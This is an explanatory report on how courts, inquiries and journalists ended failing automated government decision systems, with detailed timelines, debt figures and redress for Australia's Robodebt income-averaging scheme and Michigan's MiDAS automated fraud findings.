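# How courts, commissions and journalists ended failing automated government decision systems, and how long it took

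## What these systems are and how to measure the delay

Since about 2000, governments have handed many decisions about individuals to software. Programs calculate benefit payments, flag claims that look fraudulent, set hours of home care, adjust exam grades and supply evidence for prosecutions. Some of these programs gave wrong results, and agencies that relied on them demanded debts nobody owed, accused honest people of crimes or cut care that disabled people needed. In the best-documented cases, the harm lasted from a few days to well over a decade, until a court, an official inquiry or a newspaper forced an end to it. The measured length depends a good deal on the start and end dates chosen.

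### Rules, matches and scores

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely settles an official decision about a person. An officer often signs the decision at the end, but if the officer approves whatever appears on the screen, the software has largely settled it.

The simplest systems apply a fixed rule, such as looking up the statutory rate for a household's size and paying that amount. A data match compares two sets of records. A benefits agency might compare the wages a claimant declared with those in the tax office's records, and treat any gap as a sign of overpayment. A risk score is a number used to rank people by, for example, their estimated likelihood of fraud, and officials then check those at the top of the list.

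Governments disagree about whether the definition should include the simplest systems. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, covers any computer system that automates part or all of an administrative decision, including one that calculates a payment from a formula in legislation. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes data matching, scores and estimates of fraud, even when an officer makes the final decision, but excludes software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. The Australian definition is safer for a study of failures, because a programmer can get a formula wrong, and an agency that has misread its own statute will believe it is applying a clear legal criterion.

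Machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from past data, plays a small part in the famous failures, partly because governments often use simpler tools. *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024) surveyed public bodies in the Australian state of New South Wales and found wide interest in AI but mostly simpler tools in use. State departments and agencies reported 136 systems. Of the 99 with a recorded technology, 45 used structured decision-making, which guides an official through set steps. Replies were voluntary, and only 77 of the 206 state bodies answered, so the count is rough.

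The other reason is that a bad rule can do damage without machine learning. A misreading of the law written into the code produces the same mistake for every person the program handles. Even a risk score can be a list of factors and points that officials chose by hand. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that the trouble typically comes from how an agency uses a system, not from the technology. One of their examples is from New South Wales, where parents can register a birth online with no official involved. The law forbids offensive names, but the designers had not foreseen that anyone would enter one, such as "Methamphetamine Rules", and a journalist found that the system let her register a name that broke the rule.

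### Four dates

Four dates are enough to compare one case with another.

*First harm* is the earliest documented date on which the system wronged someone. It is usually later than the launch. The true first harm may be earlier than the documented one, since an inquiry can find an earlier victim, so most measured delays are minimums.

*First warning* is the earliest documented notice to the responsible body that the system was wrong or unlawful. It can come from a lawyer, auditor or claimant, but the claim must be that the method behind the bills is mistaken. A claimant's complaint that her own bill is mistaken does not count.

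The *stop* is the date on which the harmful use ended, even if the software went on running for other purposes.

*Redress* means repayment, compensation or the quashing of past decisions. It often takes years to complete, so a date for redress needs a note on whether it marks the first payment or the last. Sometimes there is no date because nobody paid.

Write H, W, S and R for these dates. The *lag*, where no other pair of dates is named, is the time from first harm to stop, S − H, and it splits into two parts:

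S − H = (W − H) + (S − W)

The part of the lag before the warning, W − H, is how long the fault went unnoticed, or at least unreported. The part after it, S − W, is how long the agency took to stop the system once warned. Two systems with the same lag can have very different splits. If someone warned the agency before the launch, W − H is negative, and officials had notice for the whole time that people were being hurt. R − S is the wait for repair.

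An invented case shows how much the choice of dates matters. A city housing office starts a data match in March 2014 to find tenants who under-reported their wages. The program confuses people who share a surname and a birth date, and in June 2014 the first innocent tenant gets a demand for repayment. In February 2015 an internal auditor writes a memo explaining the fault, but nothing changes. A newspaper prints the story in September 2016, and in January 2017 the office stops sending new demands but keeps deducting money from tenants who have already received one. It ends the deductions in October 2017, a week before a court is due to rule. The office starts paying refunds in April 2019 and finishes in December 2020.

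| Counted from | Counted to | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper story | End of new demands | 4 |
| First harm | End of new demands | 31 |
| First warning | End of deductions | 32 |
| First harm | End of deductions | 40 |
| First harm | Last repayment | 78 |

Every row is true, so a spokesman for the office could tell reporters that it acted within four months, and a tenant from the first batch could answer that it took six and a half years. The lag as defined above is 40 months, because the deductions were part of the harm and the harmful use ended only when they did. The office's main failure was that it was slow to act on a fault it knew about. The auditor's memo came 8 months into the lag, so the office had an accurate account of the fault on file for the other 32 months, or four fifths of the time.

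The lag describes the whole system, so an individual victim may have been affected for less time. A tenant who received a demand in December 2016, for example, lived with the deductions for ten months at most. A full account of harm would also need the number of people affected each month, which few public records show.

### What exactly stopped

"The city scrapped the program" can mean at least three things, none of which implies the others. The housing office might switch the software off. It might keep the software but end one use of it, for instance by still using the match to correct addresses but no longer to bill people. Or it might review the demands it has already sent and cancel the wrong ones.

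Agencies often end only one use of a system, because large programs do many jobs and the agency needs a *fallback process*, a procedure for making the decisions when the automated system is off. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists government systems that agencies had paused or cancelled, and its entry for Michigan records the end of automated fraud assessments, not the end of the software that had produced them. The boundaries of a system can also be unclear. As Weatherall and colleagues point out, a big database that feeds several automated functions can count as one system or as many, so the same event can look like a partial change or a complete shutdown.

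Agencies most often leave past decisions uncorrected. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms in government and business, and found that in most cases where the owner dropped a working system, it did not reconsider the decisions already made. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) found cases of the reverse, in which an agency gave relief to the few people who sued but kept the system running for everyone else. Stopping a system and giving redress therefore need separate evidence.

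Reversal also needs some preparation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to have a way to find out how many people an error affected, and to correct it without waiting for each of them to complain. Even then, the replacement decision may be wrong. The Australian Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who commission new legislation, tells them to consider whether a person can appeal against a decision that an official has substituted for the computer's. Staff may also keep using a withdrawn system's categories and thresholds as informal good practice, according to *AI Debris* (2026), which would leave some of the harm in place after the official stop. This is an argument about institutions more than a measured effect, but it is a reason to check what officials did after the announcement.

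### Who can order a halt

An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints against public bodies. Most can recommend a remedy and publish their findings, but cannot order an agency to act. The NSW Ombudsman's evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence*, describes how the office recommended that Revenue NSW, the state's debt collector, give debtors better information and improve its safeguards. If an agency ignores an ombudsman's advice, the ombudsman can usually take the matter to the legislature and the press.

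A public auditor examines whether an agency spent its money lawfully and effectively, and reports to the legislature. Auditors can often see internal files that complainants cannot, but they too have no general power to switch a system off.

A tribunal hears appeals from individuals and in many countries can make the decision again itself, which Australian lawyers call merits review. Its ruling binds the agency only in that case. The agency can repay the claimant and keep applying the same method to other people, unless another rule requires it to follow the tribunal's reasoning in later cases.

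Judicial review is a court's examination of whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it made the best decision. If the body broke the law, the court can quash the decision, declare the practice unlawful or forbid the body to continue it, so judicial review is the clearest way to force a system to stop. It requires a claimant with standing, a lawyer and usually a lot of time, and the judge may still limit the order to the parties in the case.

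A class action is a single lawsuit on behalf of many people with the same grievance. It usually leads to a payment, through a judgment or a settlement. In some legal systems, especially American ones, the court can also issue an injunction, an order to stop, so a class action is a second way to halt an automated system.

A commission of inquiry is a temporary body that a government or legislature appoints to find out what went wrong. It can often compel witnesses to testify and obtain documents, but it ends in a report and recommendations. Many inquiries start after the harmful use has ended, but they help measure the delay because they uncover the old memos and legal advice that establish the date of the first warning.

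Of these six, only courts can ordinarily order an agency to stop, though legislatures can do so by statute and some regulators have powers of their own. Journalists cannot, but an agency may find front-page coverage harder to ignore than a recommendation.

### External and internal stops

An *external stop* is one ordered or forced by someone outside the agency, whether a court, a legislature, an inquiry, a regulator or the press. An *internal stop* is one the agency chooses on its own evidence, before outside pressure compels it. The distinction is hard to apply because an agency that expects to lose can stop the system before it is forced to.

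The housing office in the earlier example ended the deductions a week before judgment. No judge had ordered it to, so the decision was formally voluntary. The tenants' lawyers now had what they wanted and might well drop the case, leaving the court with nothing to rule on. Whether the stop was internal depends on what the office would have done without the lawsuit, which outsiders can rarely see. In this case, the office had the auditor's memo for 32 months without ending the deductions, and stopped only because of the court date. The stop was therefore external, even though the office signed the order itself.

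When an agency backs down before a court rules, the failing system can end sooner, but people can wait longer for redress. The legal question stays open, so those who were not party to the lawsuit have no ruling to rely on when they ask for their money back.

Researchers differ on which stops count as voluntary. Johnson and colleagues sort cases by who took the formal decision, and find that owners dropped most of the abandoned systems by choice. They count an Oregon child-welfare tool as one of these, though officials gave it up two weeks after a news agency's story about it, which looks like an external stop if the test is outside pressure. They also say that few owners explained their decisions publicly, and that unpublished reasons may have played a part. Redden and colleagues instead allow each cancellation to have several causes. This describes the events more accurately, but it doesn't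 show how often agencies stop without outside pressure.

Dates don't always show who caused a change. iTnews' *Revenue NSW unlawfully collected debts using automated system* reports that the state's debt collector used an unlawful automated process between 2016 and 2019, in some cases emptying the bank accounts of vulnerable people, and then made technical changes. The NSW Ombudsman exposed the conduct in a report published in November 2021. Although the changes came before the report, this order is weak evidence of who caused them, because an ombudsman can question an agency long before publishing a report.

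### How the cases were chosen

This report compares cases that have a good public record, such as judgments, inquiry reports, audits or documents that reporters obtained, because the delay can't be measured without dates. An outside actor also had to matter to the outcome, since other cases would show little about how courts, commissions and journalists end these systems.

Both conditions skew the selection, because faults that staff quietly fixed in the first week and faults that nobody has noticed yet leave no judgment or headline. Pi and colleagues acknowledge the same slant towards high-profile incidents in their 43 cases. There is no full list of government systems from which to draw a fairer sample. Redden and colleagues found 61 cancelled or paused systems, mostly by asking experts and searching public documents, and do not claim to have found them all. *Applied and Filtered* (2026),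 an audit of one public employment agency, notes that independent checks on systems still in use are also scarce. The average delay in well-documented scandals would therefore not be a reliable estimate of the delay to expect from the next faulty system.

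## Australia's Robodebt scheme, 2015 to 2019

Robodebt is the popular name for a programme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Software compared people's tax records with the earnings they had declared to the benefits office, and officials treated many differences as debts. The method was unlawful and gave wrong results for people with irregular earnings. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) puts the unlawful claims at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people.

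Two departments were responsible for the scheme. Human Services ran it and paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, while Social Services handled benefits policy. Much of what happened inside them became public only in 2023, through a royal commission of inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview chapter of her findings.

### How averaging created a debt

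Australians who are out of work or on low pay get a benefit that depends on their earnings in each fortnight. Someone who works one fortnight and not the next can still get support for the second, so claimants report their earnings for each fortnight. Employers send the tax office a total for the year and do not have to say when in that year the person worked.

Robodebt estimated a person's fortnightly income from the yearly total. Human Services obtained the employer's figure and compared it with what the person had declared. If the two differed, the department wrote to the person asking for an explanation online. If the person did not give a satisfactory one, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the stated period of employment. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight as if the person had earned that average. Any benefit paid above the recalculated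 amount became a debt, and the department could add a 10 per cent "recovery fee".

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13. While out of work she correctly draws a benefit of A$530 a fortnight. In a simplified version of the rules, the first A$100 of fortnightly income leaves the benefit untouched, and each further dollar reduces it by 60 cents. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Spread over 26 fortnights, that makes A$1,000 each, and the reduction is

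0.6 × (1,000 − 100) = A$540

which is more than the whole benefit.

| Per fortnight, in A$ | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | 2,000 | 0 |
| Benefit correctly paid | 0 | 530 |
| Income after averaging | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | 0 | 0 |
| Supposed overpayment | 0 | 530 |

The supposed debt is 13 × A$530 = A$6,890, or A$7,579 with the fee. She actually owes nothing.

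If her employer had reported the job as lasting only the first half of the year, the software would have spread the A$26,000 over 13 fortnights, calculated her correct income of A$2,000 a fortnight and found no debt. Averaging also worked for people who earned the same amount all year, but it failed for casual workers and many students. In an article for Austaxpolicy about his report to the Royal Commission, Peter Whiteford points out that the academic and tax years do not coincide, so one tax year can contain both months of study on a benefit and months of full-time pay.

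People could avoid the debt by proving what they had earned each fortnight. For the oldest debts, that meant finding payslips from about five years before, although Human Services' website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Former claimants had often moved house and never saw the letter, and if they didn't reply, the software averaged their income. People who did reply could also end up with a debt, because the website asked them to confirm the employer's total, which might well be right for the year, without warning them that the department would then average it.

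The Royal Commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described Robodebt as a system of business rules that could not depart from its defined steps. It involved no machine learning. The data match already existed before 2015, when compliance officers picked out about 20,000 files a year with the strongest signs of overpayment, contacted the person, and if necessary asked the employer for detailed pay records before claiming any money. They sometimes averaged income, but only in limited circumstances and often when the person agreed that the average was accurate. Robodebt made averaging the default and cut out most of the officers' work, because the forecast savings depended on it.

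### The legal advice of 2014

When Human Services suggested averaging income in late 2014, Social Services asked its in-house lawyers for an opinion. They replied that the Social Security Act 1991 required the department to look at actual fortnightly income, so averaging might be inconsistent with it. Policy staff added that a debt calculated this way might be wrong.

The ministers for both departments received this advice in a February 2015 briefing, which said the scheme would need a change in the law. On 20 February Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, agreed that officials should work on it. By 3 March the warning was gone. The proposal drafted for Cabinet did not mention averaging, and it said that no legislation was needed and that the departments would assess income in the same way as before. The Royal Commission called that last claim false. It also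 noted that an honest bill would have had to change, retrospectively, the rules under which people had received benefits years earlier. Parliament and the public would certainly have objected.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officers during the preparation of the Cabinet submission (*Operation Myrtleford executive summary*).

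The legal advice of late 2014 counts as the first warning, and it came before the scheme had harmed anyone. The lawyers had written cautiously, and the department had some history of using averaging, so an official might at first have thought its legality was an open question. But in Beach's view the lack of a legal basis "certainly became clear by 2017", if it wasn't already clear in March 2015.

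### From pilot to 20,000 letters a week

The pilot began in April 2015, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the commission's summary of its report. Beach dates the scheme from about July. Officers still handled cases by hand, but they already relied on tax data to raise a debt when a person didn't reply, so the first harm dates from mid-2015.

Only about 40 per cent of the people in the 2015 pilots contacted the Department of Human Services. The department could have concluded from this that the full scheme would rely on averaged income for most of the people it targeted, because they had not replied. It went ahead without a proper evaluation. The government was counting on the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

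An online version went to a small group in July 2016 and into general use in September. The last part of the trial had covered about 1,000 people. Human Services then began sending 20,000 notifications a week, as many as the files its officers used to review in a year. The website sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when an employer's name differed between the two sets of records. Nobody had tested the screens with users. Staff had left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

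By December 2016, newspapers and social media were full of stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first learned of the debt from a debt collector. One report was about a young man's suicide. That month the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the human services minister and identified the averaging itself as a source of error, as the government's own lawyers already had.

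Ministers attacked the critics and insisted that nothing about the system had changed. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's own figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair* (2026) reports that in 2017 Centrelink took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne woman. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017.

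### Tribunal, Ombudsman and Senate

People could appeal a Robodebt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could set the debt aside. Some tribunal members did so because an average cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. These decisions began in 2016, according to *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, an answer Shorten gave in parliament as minister for government services.

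Human Services disagreed with the decisions, and its agreement with Social Services required it to refer such decisions for a possible appeal to the tribunal's second tier. An appeal might have settled the question for everybody. If the government did not want to appeal, the law required the head of Social Services to take relevant tribunal decisions into account when applying policy. Human Services avoided both courses. It followed the tribunal's direction in the individual case by looking for other evidence of that person's income, but kept averaging income for everyone else.

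Hardly anyone outside the department could learn of the tribunal's rulings against robodebt. First-tier hearings were private, with only the claimant present, and the tribunal did not publish these decisions, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* explains. Claimants therefore had no way of finding out that someone else had won with the same argument. The rulings did not circulate widely inside the department either. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its internal reviews, admitted that she had never read a significant 2017 decision that robodebts were not legally enforceable, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

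The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation on his own initiative in early 2017 and asked, among other things, whether averaging was legal. Social Services sent him a new opinion from an in-house lawyer, who thought averaging was acceptable "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. The department did not at first send the 2014 advice. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over and said Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the tax data. In fact, the proposal had always included that step. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled him.

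In his April 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised the scheme's technical faults but stated that its business rules accurately captured the requirements of the law. Human Services staff had contributed a good deal to the text. The Ombudsman had been lied to, but he also had the 2014 advice by then, and the Royal Commission thought the departments' explanation of it unconvincing. The report probably prolonged the scheme, because ministers and officials cited it for the next two years to anyone who questioned the legality of averaging.

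A Senate committee examined the scheme and made adverse findings, but a committee of one house of parliament can only make recommendations. Ministers answered the committee, as they did other critics, by citing the Ombudsman's conclusions, and they continued the scheme.

Human Services responded to some of the practical complaints, but its repairs left the averaging unchanged. The online system worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to deal with enquiries, and it engaged the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help fix the clumsier parts. The consultants prepared a critical report, which the department never formally received.

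In 2018 Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, published an article setting out the legal objections, and a tribunal member relied on it in a decision against the government. Social Services, which had paid little attention to the tribunal until then, asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In a draft delivered in August 2018, the firm concluded that the law did not permit the department to calculate a person's entitlement by averaging the employer's figures. Social Services did not ask the firm to finalise the draft and did not act on it. The Ombudsman raised the legal question again that year, but Human Services persuaded him to leave it out of his 2019 follow-up report.

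### Masterton and Amato

Two people with robodebts, Masterton and Amato, applied to the Federal Court for judicial review in 2019. A public ruling against income averaging in either case would have threatened every other robodebt.

The first case was Masterton. In March 2019 the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own legal service, advised Human Services that averaging could not establish a debt for someone whose income varied, and that no statute allowed the department to treat it as proof. The department chose to recalculate Masterton's debt from other evidence rather than defend averaging in court and get a ruling. It arrived at nil and hoped that the case would end.

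With the debt at nil, the court would probably have nothing left to rule on, so settling postponed a decision on averaging. Settling was also cheap, because the average person's robodebt was about A$4,000 on Beach's totals, and giving up one debt protected a scheme that the department expected to bring in hundreds of millions. The tactic stops working only when claimants with lawyers keep coming, or when an applicant has something at stake that the government cannot cancel.

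At the Solicitor's suggestion, Human Services also asked for an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser below the Attorney-General. An official, Mr Ffrench, had briefed the responsible minister, Stuart Robert. According to a passage of the Royal Commission's report reposted by the blog North Coast Voices, Ffrench thought Robert might have said in that meeting that legal advice is merely an opinion until a court declares the law. Ffrench kept no note, so this is weak evidence of how much weight Robert gave to such advice, but a government that holds this view and settles every test case will never receive a court ruling that obliges it to stop.

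The Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not show that a debt existed, or how large it was, without further evidence that the person had earned a steady fortnightly income over exactly the dates the employer had given. The government then agreed to settle the Amato case on terms that included a declaration by the court.

On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the government would no longer raise debts solely on the basis of averaged income. Later that month the Federal Court declared, with the consent of both sides, that averaged income data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. In effect the court ruled the scheme unlawful, as news reports often say (for example, InQueensland's *Gross betrayal dishonesty and collusion ministers ignored or dismissed robodebt concerns*, 2023). But no judge had heard the government defend averaging,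 and the announcement came before the order. The stop was still external, judged by what the government would have done without the lawsuits. It had received much the same legal advice in August 2018, when no case was before the court, and had done nothing.

| Date | Event | Months until November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers question averaging | about 60 |
| April 2015 | Pilot starts | 55 |
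| September 2016 | Online system in general use | 38 |
| December 2016 | Welfare council writes to the minister | 35 |
| April 2017 | Ombudsman's report | 31 |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz draft | 15 |
| March 2019 | Government Solicitor's advice | 8 |
| September 2019 | Solicitor-General's opinion | 2 |

The lag from first harm to stop is therefore 55 months if counted from the pilot in April 2015, or 52 months if counted from Beach's date of July. The stop could arguably be dated later. In his statement as prime minister, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese says that the scheme ended only in 2020, and the Federal Court of Australia paper gives June of that year. The November 2019 announcement ended new debts based on averaging alone, but people who already had such debts didn't learn until May 2020 that the government would cancel them. If those outstanding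 demands count as continuing harm, the lag is about five years.

### Refunds and the first class action

On the day of the minister's announcement, a group of past and present claimants filed a class action. Their main claim was unjust enrichment, that the government held money it had no right to take. In May 2020, the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on this point. The government then announced that it would refund repayments on debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and reduce the unpaid debts to zero.

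People who lost money in 2016 got it back without suing, but only because other people had sued. The refunds covered only the money taken, with nothing for distress or the lost use of that money. The government settled the class action in November 2020, on the day set for the trial, and the court approved the settlement on 11 June 2021. The settlement added about A$112 million, which The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal* describes as interest. Only people from whom the government had recovered money received a share.

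### Why it continued

The royal commission sat from August 2022 to July 2023, after a change of government. It heard 115 witnesses but found little direct evidence of who had made which decisions, and it reconstructed events largely from emails and briefing papers.

The Royal Commission found that public servants had gone to great lengths to deliver the savings ministers wanted, and that some had used dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation. For instance, they could leave an unwelcome legal opinion in draft and then treat it as if nobody had given it. The scheme was designed hastily, and nobody consulted welfare organisations about how it would affect people. The Commission also blamed politicians of both main parties for talking about welfare fraud as if it were common, when the evidence showed very little of it. It named four institutions that should have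 acted as a check on the scheme but did not: the Ombudsman, the tribunal, the information commissioner and the office that coordinates the government's legal work.

According to InQueensland, the scheme was meant to save A$4.7 billion, but it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million. Officials had assumed that every mismatch in the tax data probably meant a debt, and had overlooked that the earlier manual reviews had already dealt with the largest ones.

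The government accepted the inquiry's recommendations, at least in principle. Holding individuals to account took longer. In a sealed chapter, the inquiry referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The commission at first declined to investigate, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, as SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog* reports. It reversed that decision and opened an investigation in April 2025. NACC (2026), published on 11 March 2026, found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not. The commission referred neither Withnell nor Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to investigators could not be used in a criminal trial.

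Morrison was one of the four. Morrison (2026) says in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the findings also clear him of the royal commission's allegation that he misled Cabinet. The anti-corruption commission had to decide whether particular acts met a statutory definition of corruption, while the royal commission asked how the scheme had come about and why it lasted. Even so, by Morrison's account, the two bodies disagree about what he did in 2015.

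A separate inquiry into breaches of the public service's code of conduct received 16 referrals, according to the Australian Public Service Commission (APSC). Some former department heads objected that the law did not clearly allow the inquiry to judge them, and those cases could not finish until parliament amended the Public Service Act in August 2024.

### The second settlement

The royal commission probably helped the victims most by publishing thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled the class action in 2020. Some of the documents suggested that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. In September 2024 two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against the settlement. They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that an official knowingly or recklessly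 broke the law and knew of, or was indifferent to, the harm.

The government settled again in September 2025, and Beach approved the terms on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. People who had repaid money can take A$1,750 without further proof. People who paid nothing, and so got nothing in 2021, can take A$1,000 if they show that the false debt harmed them. Claimants from either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The terms also cover people who became ill after someone close to them died, if a robodebt had contributed to the death.

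Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, updated its page *New robodebt class action settlement* in October 2026. The page lists the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individual payments for mid-2028. Some victims will therefore wait more than eight and a half years after the scheme stopped for full redress, about twice as long as the scheme lasted.

### How many people, and how much money

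Published figures for Robodebt vary widely, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 866,857 | Possible overpayments that the 2015 plan would review, not people |
| 99,404 | People with debts from averaging in the online system by 27 January 2017 |
| About 433,000 | People with an unlawful debt over the whole scheme |
| About 381,000 | People from whom the government recovered money |

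About 52,000 people received a demand but never paid, which accounts for the gap between the last two rows. In 2023 Albanese spoke of more than 500,000 victims without saying how he got the number. He may have included people who received a letter and then supplied payslips, since the class action treats them as a separate category without a robodebt. For comparisons with other systems, 433,000 is the safest count.

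The A$1.763 billion that the government wrongly claimed includes the roughly A$751 million it recovered, so adding the two figures counts money twice. The government never collected the other A$1 billion or so. The Royal Commission gives slightly lower figures of A$1.751 billion claimed and A$746 million recovered. News reports still cite an older estimate of about A$720 million recovered from 400,000 people, which seems to date from the 2020 settlement. The press valued that settlement at A$1.2 billion by adding together refunds, cancelled demands and the A$112 million of new money.

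The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion, but that includes A$1 billion in debts people never owed and never paid. Victims will have received at most about A$1.34 billion in cash, made up of A$751 million of their own money and A$587 million in interest and compensation. The court's award to the company that funded the lawsuit and other costs are deducted from that amount.

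## Michigan's automated unemployment fraud findings, 2013 to 2015

The Unemployment Insurance Agency in the US state of Michigan pays unemployment benefits and recovers overpayments. In October 2013 it began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which could issue a finding of fraud, add a penalty of up to four times the overpayment and start collecting without an official looking at the case. The agency switched off the automatic findings after 22 months, less than half the time Robodebt lasted. It later reversed most of them, but people who wanted damages had to wait until 2024.

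The 2008 recession had left the agency in debt. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that it owed the federal government US$3.8 billion in 2010. The state auditor had also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for over three years. The agency hired CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consultancy, to help plan a new system, and in 2011 contracted with the software company FAST Enterprises to build it.

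### How a mismatch became a fraud finding

The fullest account of the process is in *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan issued in December 2020. The agency drew up "logic trees", fixed chains of if-then rules, and FAST coded them.

MiDAS looked for conflicts between the wages an employer had paid and the benefits a person had claimed. Some conflicts came from averaging, as in Australia. Employers often reported one total for a quarter, and CSG advised the agency to spread earnings evenly across it when neither the employer nor the claimant gave credible figures. Someone who lost a job partway through a quarter could then appear to have hidden pay while drawing benefits.

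MiDAS then sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to answer, and those who used the post had 14. If no answer came in time, the software recorded that the person had intentionally misled the agency. Some answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the person had indicated that any false statement was unintentional. The penalty was for intentional misrepresentation, but the program had no way to establish intent. As with Robodebt, the burden of proof fell on claimants, and the form did not explain why they were suspected. According to *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, an earlier ruling in the same lawsuit, some of the accused never received a questionnaire.

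CSG had wanted the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud, which the staff saw as too harsh on claimants. But it had proposed a less drastic design, in which MiDAS would only recommend a decision for an examiner to review, and the form would set out the facts and make clear that claimants had to answer. The agency adopted none of these safeguards.

MiDAS usually made its findings at night. It sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, along with a list of the sums due. Patti Jo Cahoo, after whom the lawsuit is named, was told to repay US$7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of US$28,380. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and arranged to intercept their state and federal tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency garnished their wages.

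Many of the accused had stopped claiming benefits long before. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the agency used MiDAS for a six-year "look back" at old claims, some from as early as 2007. These people had often moved or stopped checking their online agency accounts. Kristen Mendyk, for example, drew benefits in 2011 and 2012. MiDAS issued three fraud findings against her between November 2013 and January 2014, and the agency mailed them to an address she had left. A February 2014 statement listed her debt as US$32,748, including US$22,702 in penalties. Mendyk later conceded that she had reported her wages wrongly but said it was a mistake.

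### Who objected, and why the findings stopped

The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, ordered the switch-off around August 2015, though no court had required it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021), she acted because staff had alerted her that the system was finding fraud too often.

The official rebukes came afterwards. The US Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment insurance, warned Michigan's unemployment agency by email on 4 September 2015 that an automated system is not allowed to make a fraud determination, and confirmed this in a formal report that November. The Michigan Office of the Auditor General published its audit of MiDAS in February 2016. However, the Labor Department had started its review sometime in 2015, so the agency may already have known that questions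 were coming.

There were other signs of trouble before August. The backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (FOX 17, 2016). That spring (World Socialist Web Site, 2017), the United Auto Workers union, the Sugar Law Center in Detroit and seven people accused of fraud sued in federal court. They wanted the agency to change its practices and did not ask for money. FOX 17, a local television station, had begun a series on innocent people fined tens of thousands of dollars, and the *Detroit Metro Times* published "Criminalizing the Unemployed" on 1 July.

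Moffett-Massey testified that despite the bad press she knew of no "issues" with MiDAS. In September 2015, after the automatic findings had stopped, she told the Labor Department that its regulations did not forbid them. This fits her account that she acted because of the number of findings, not because of the legal argument. But an agency being sued would probably have denied breaking the law anyway. No document in the court's account connects her order to the lawsuit or the press. On this evidence, the agency stopped the findings itself while under outside pressure, but it is unknown how much that pressure influenced the decision. The main witness to the reason was Moffett-Massey, who was a defendant in the lawsuit.

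The date of the first warning is also uncertain. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had run the agency until 2011 and later headed its policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded". The court could not tell when he gave this advice, or whether he gave it to Moffett-Massey or her predecessor. He too was a defendant, so he had an interest in showing that he had objected early. He also drafted the agency's reply to the Labor Department, and that reply defended automatic findings. Without Geskey's testimony, the earliest clear notice is the federal lawsuit, a few months before the switch-off.

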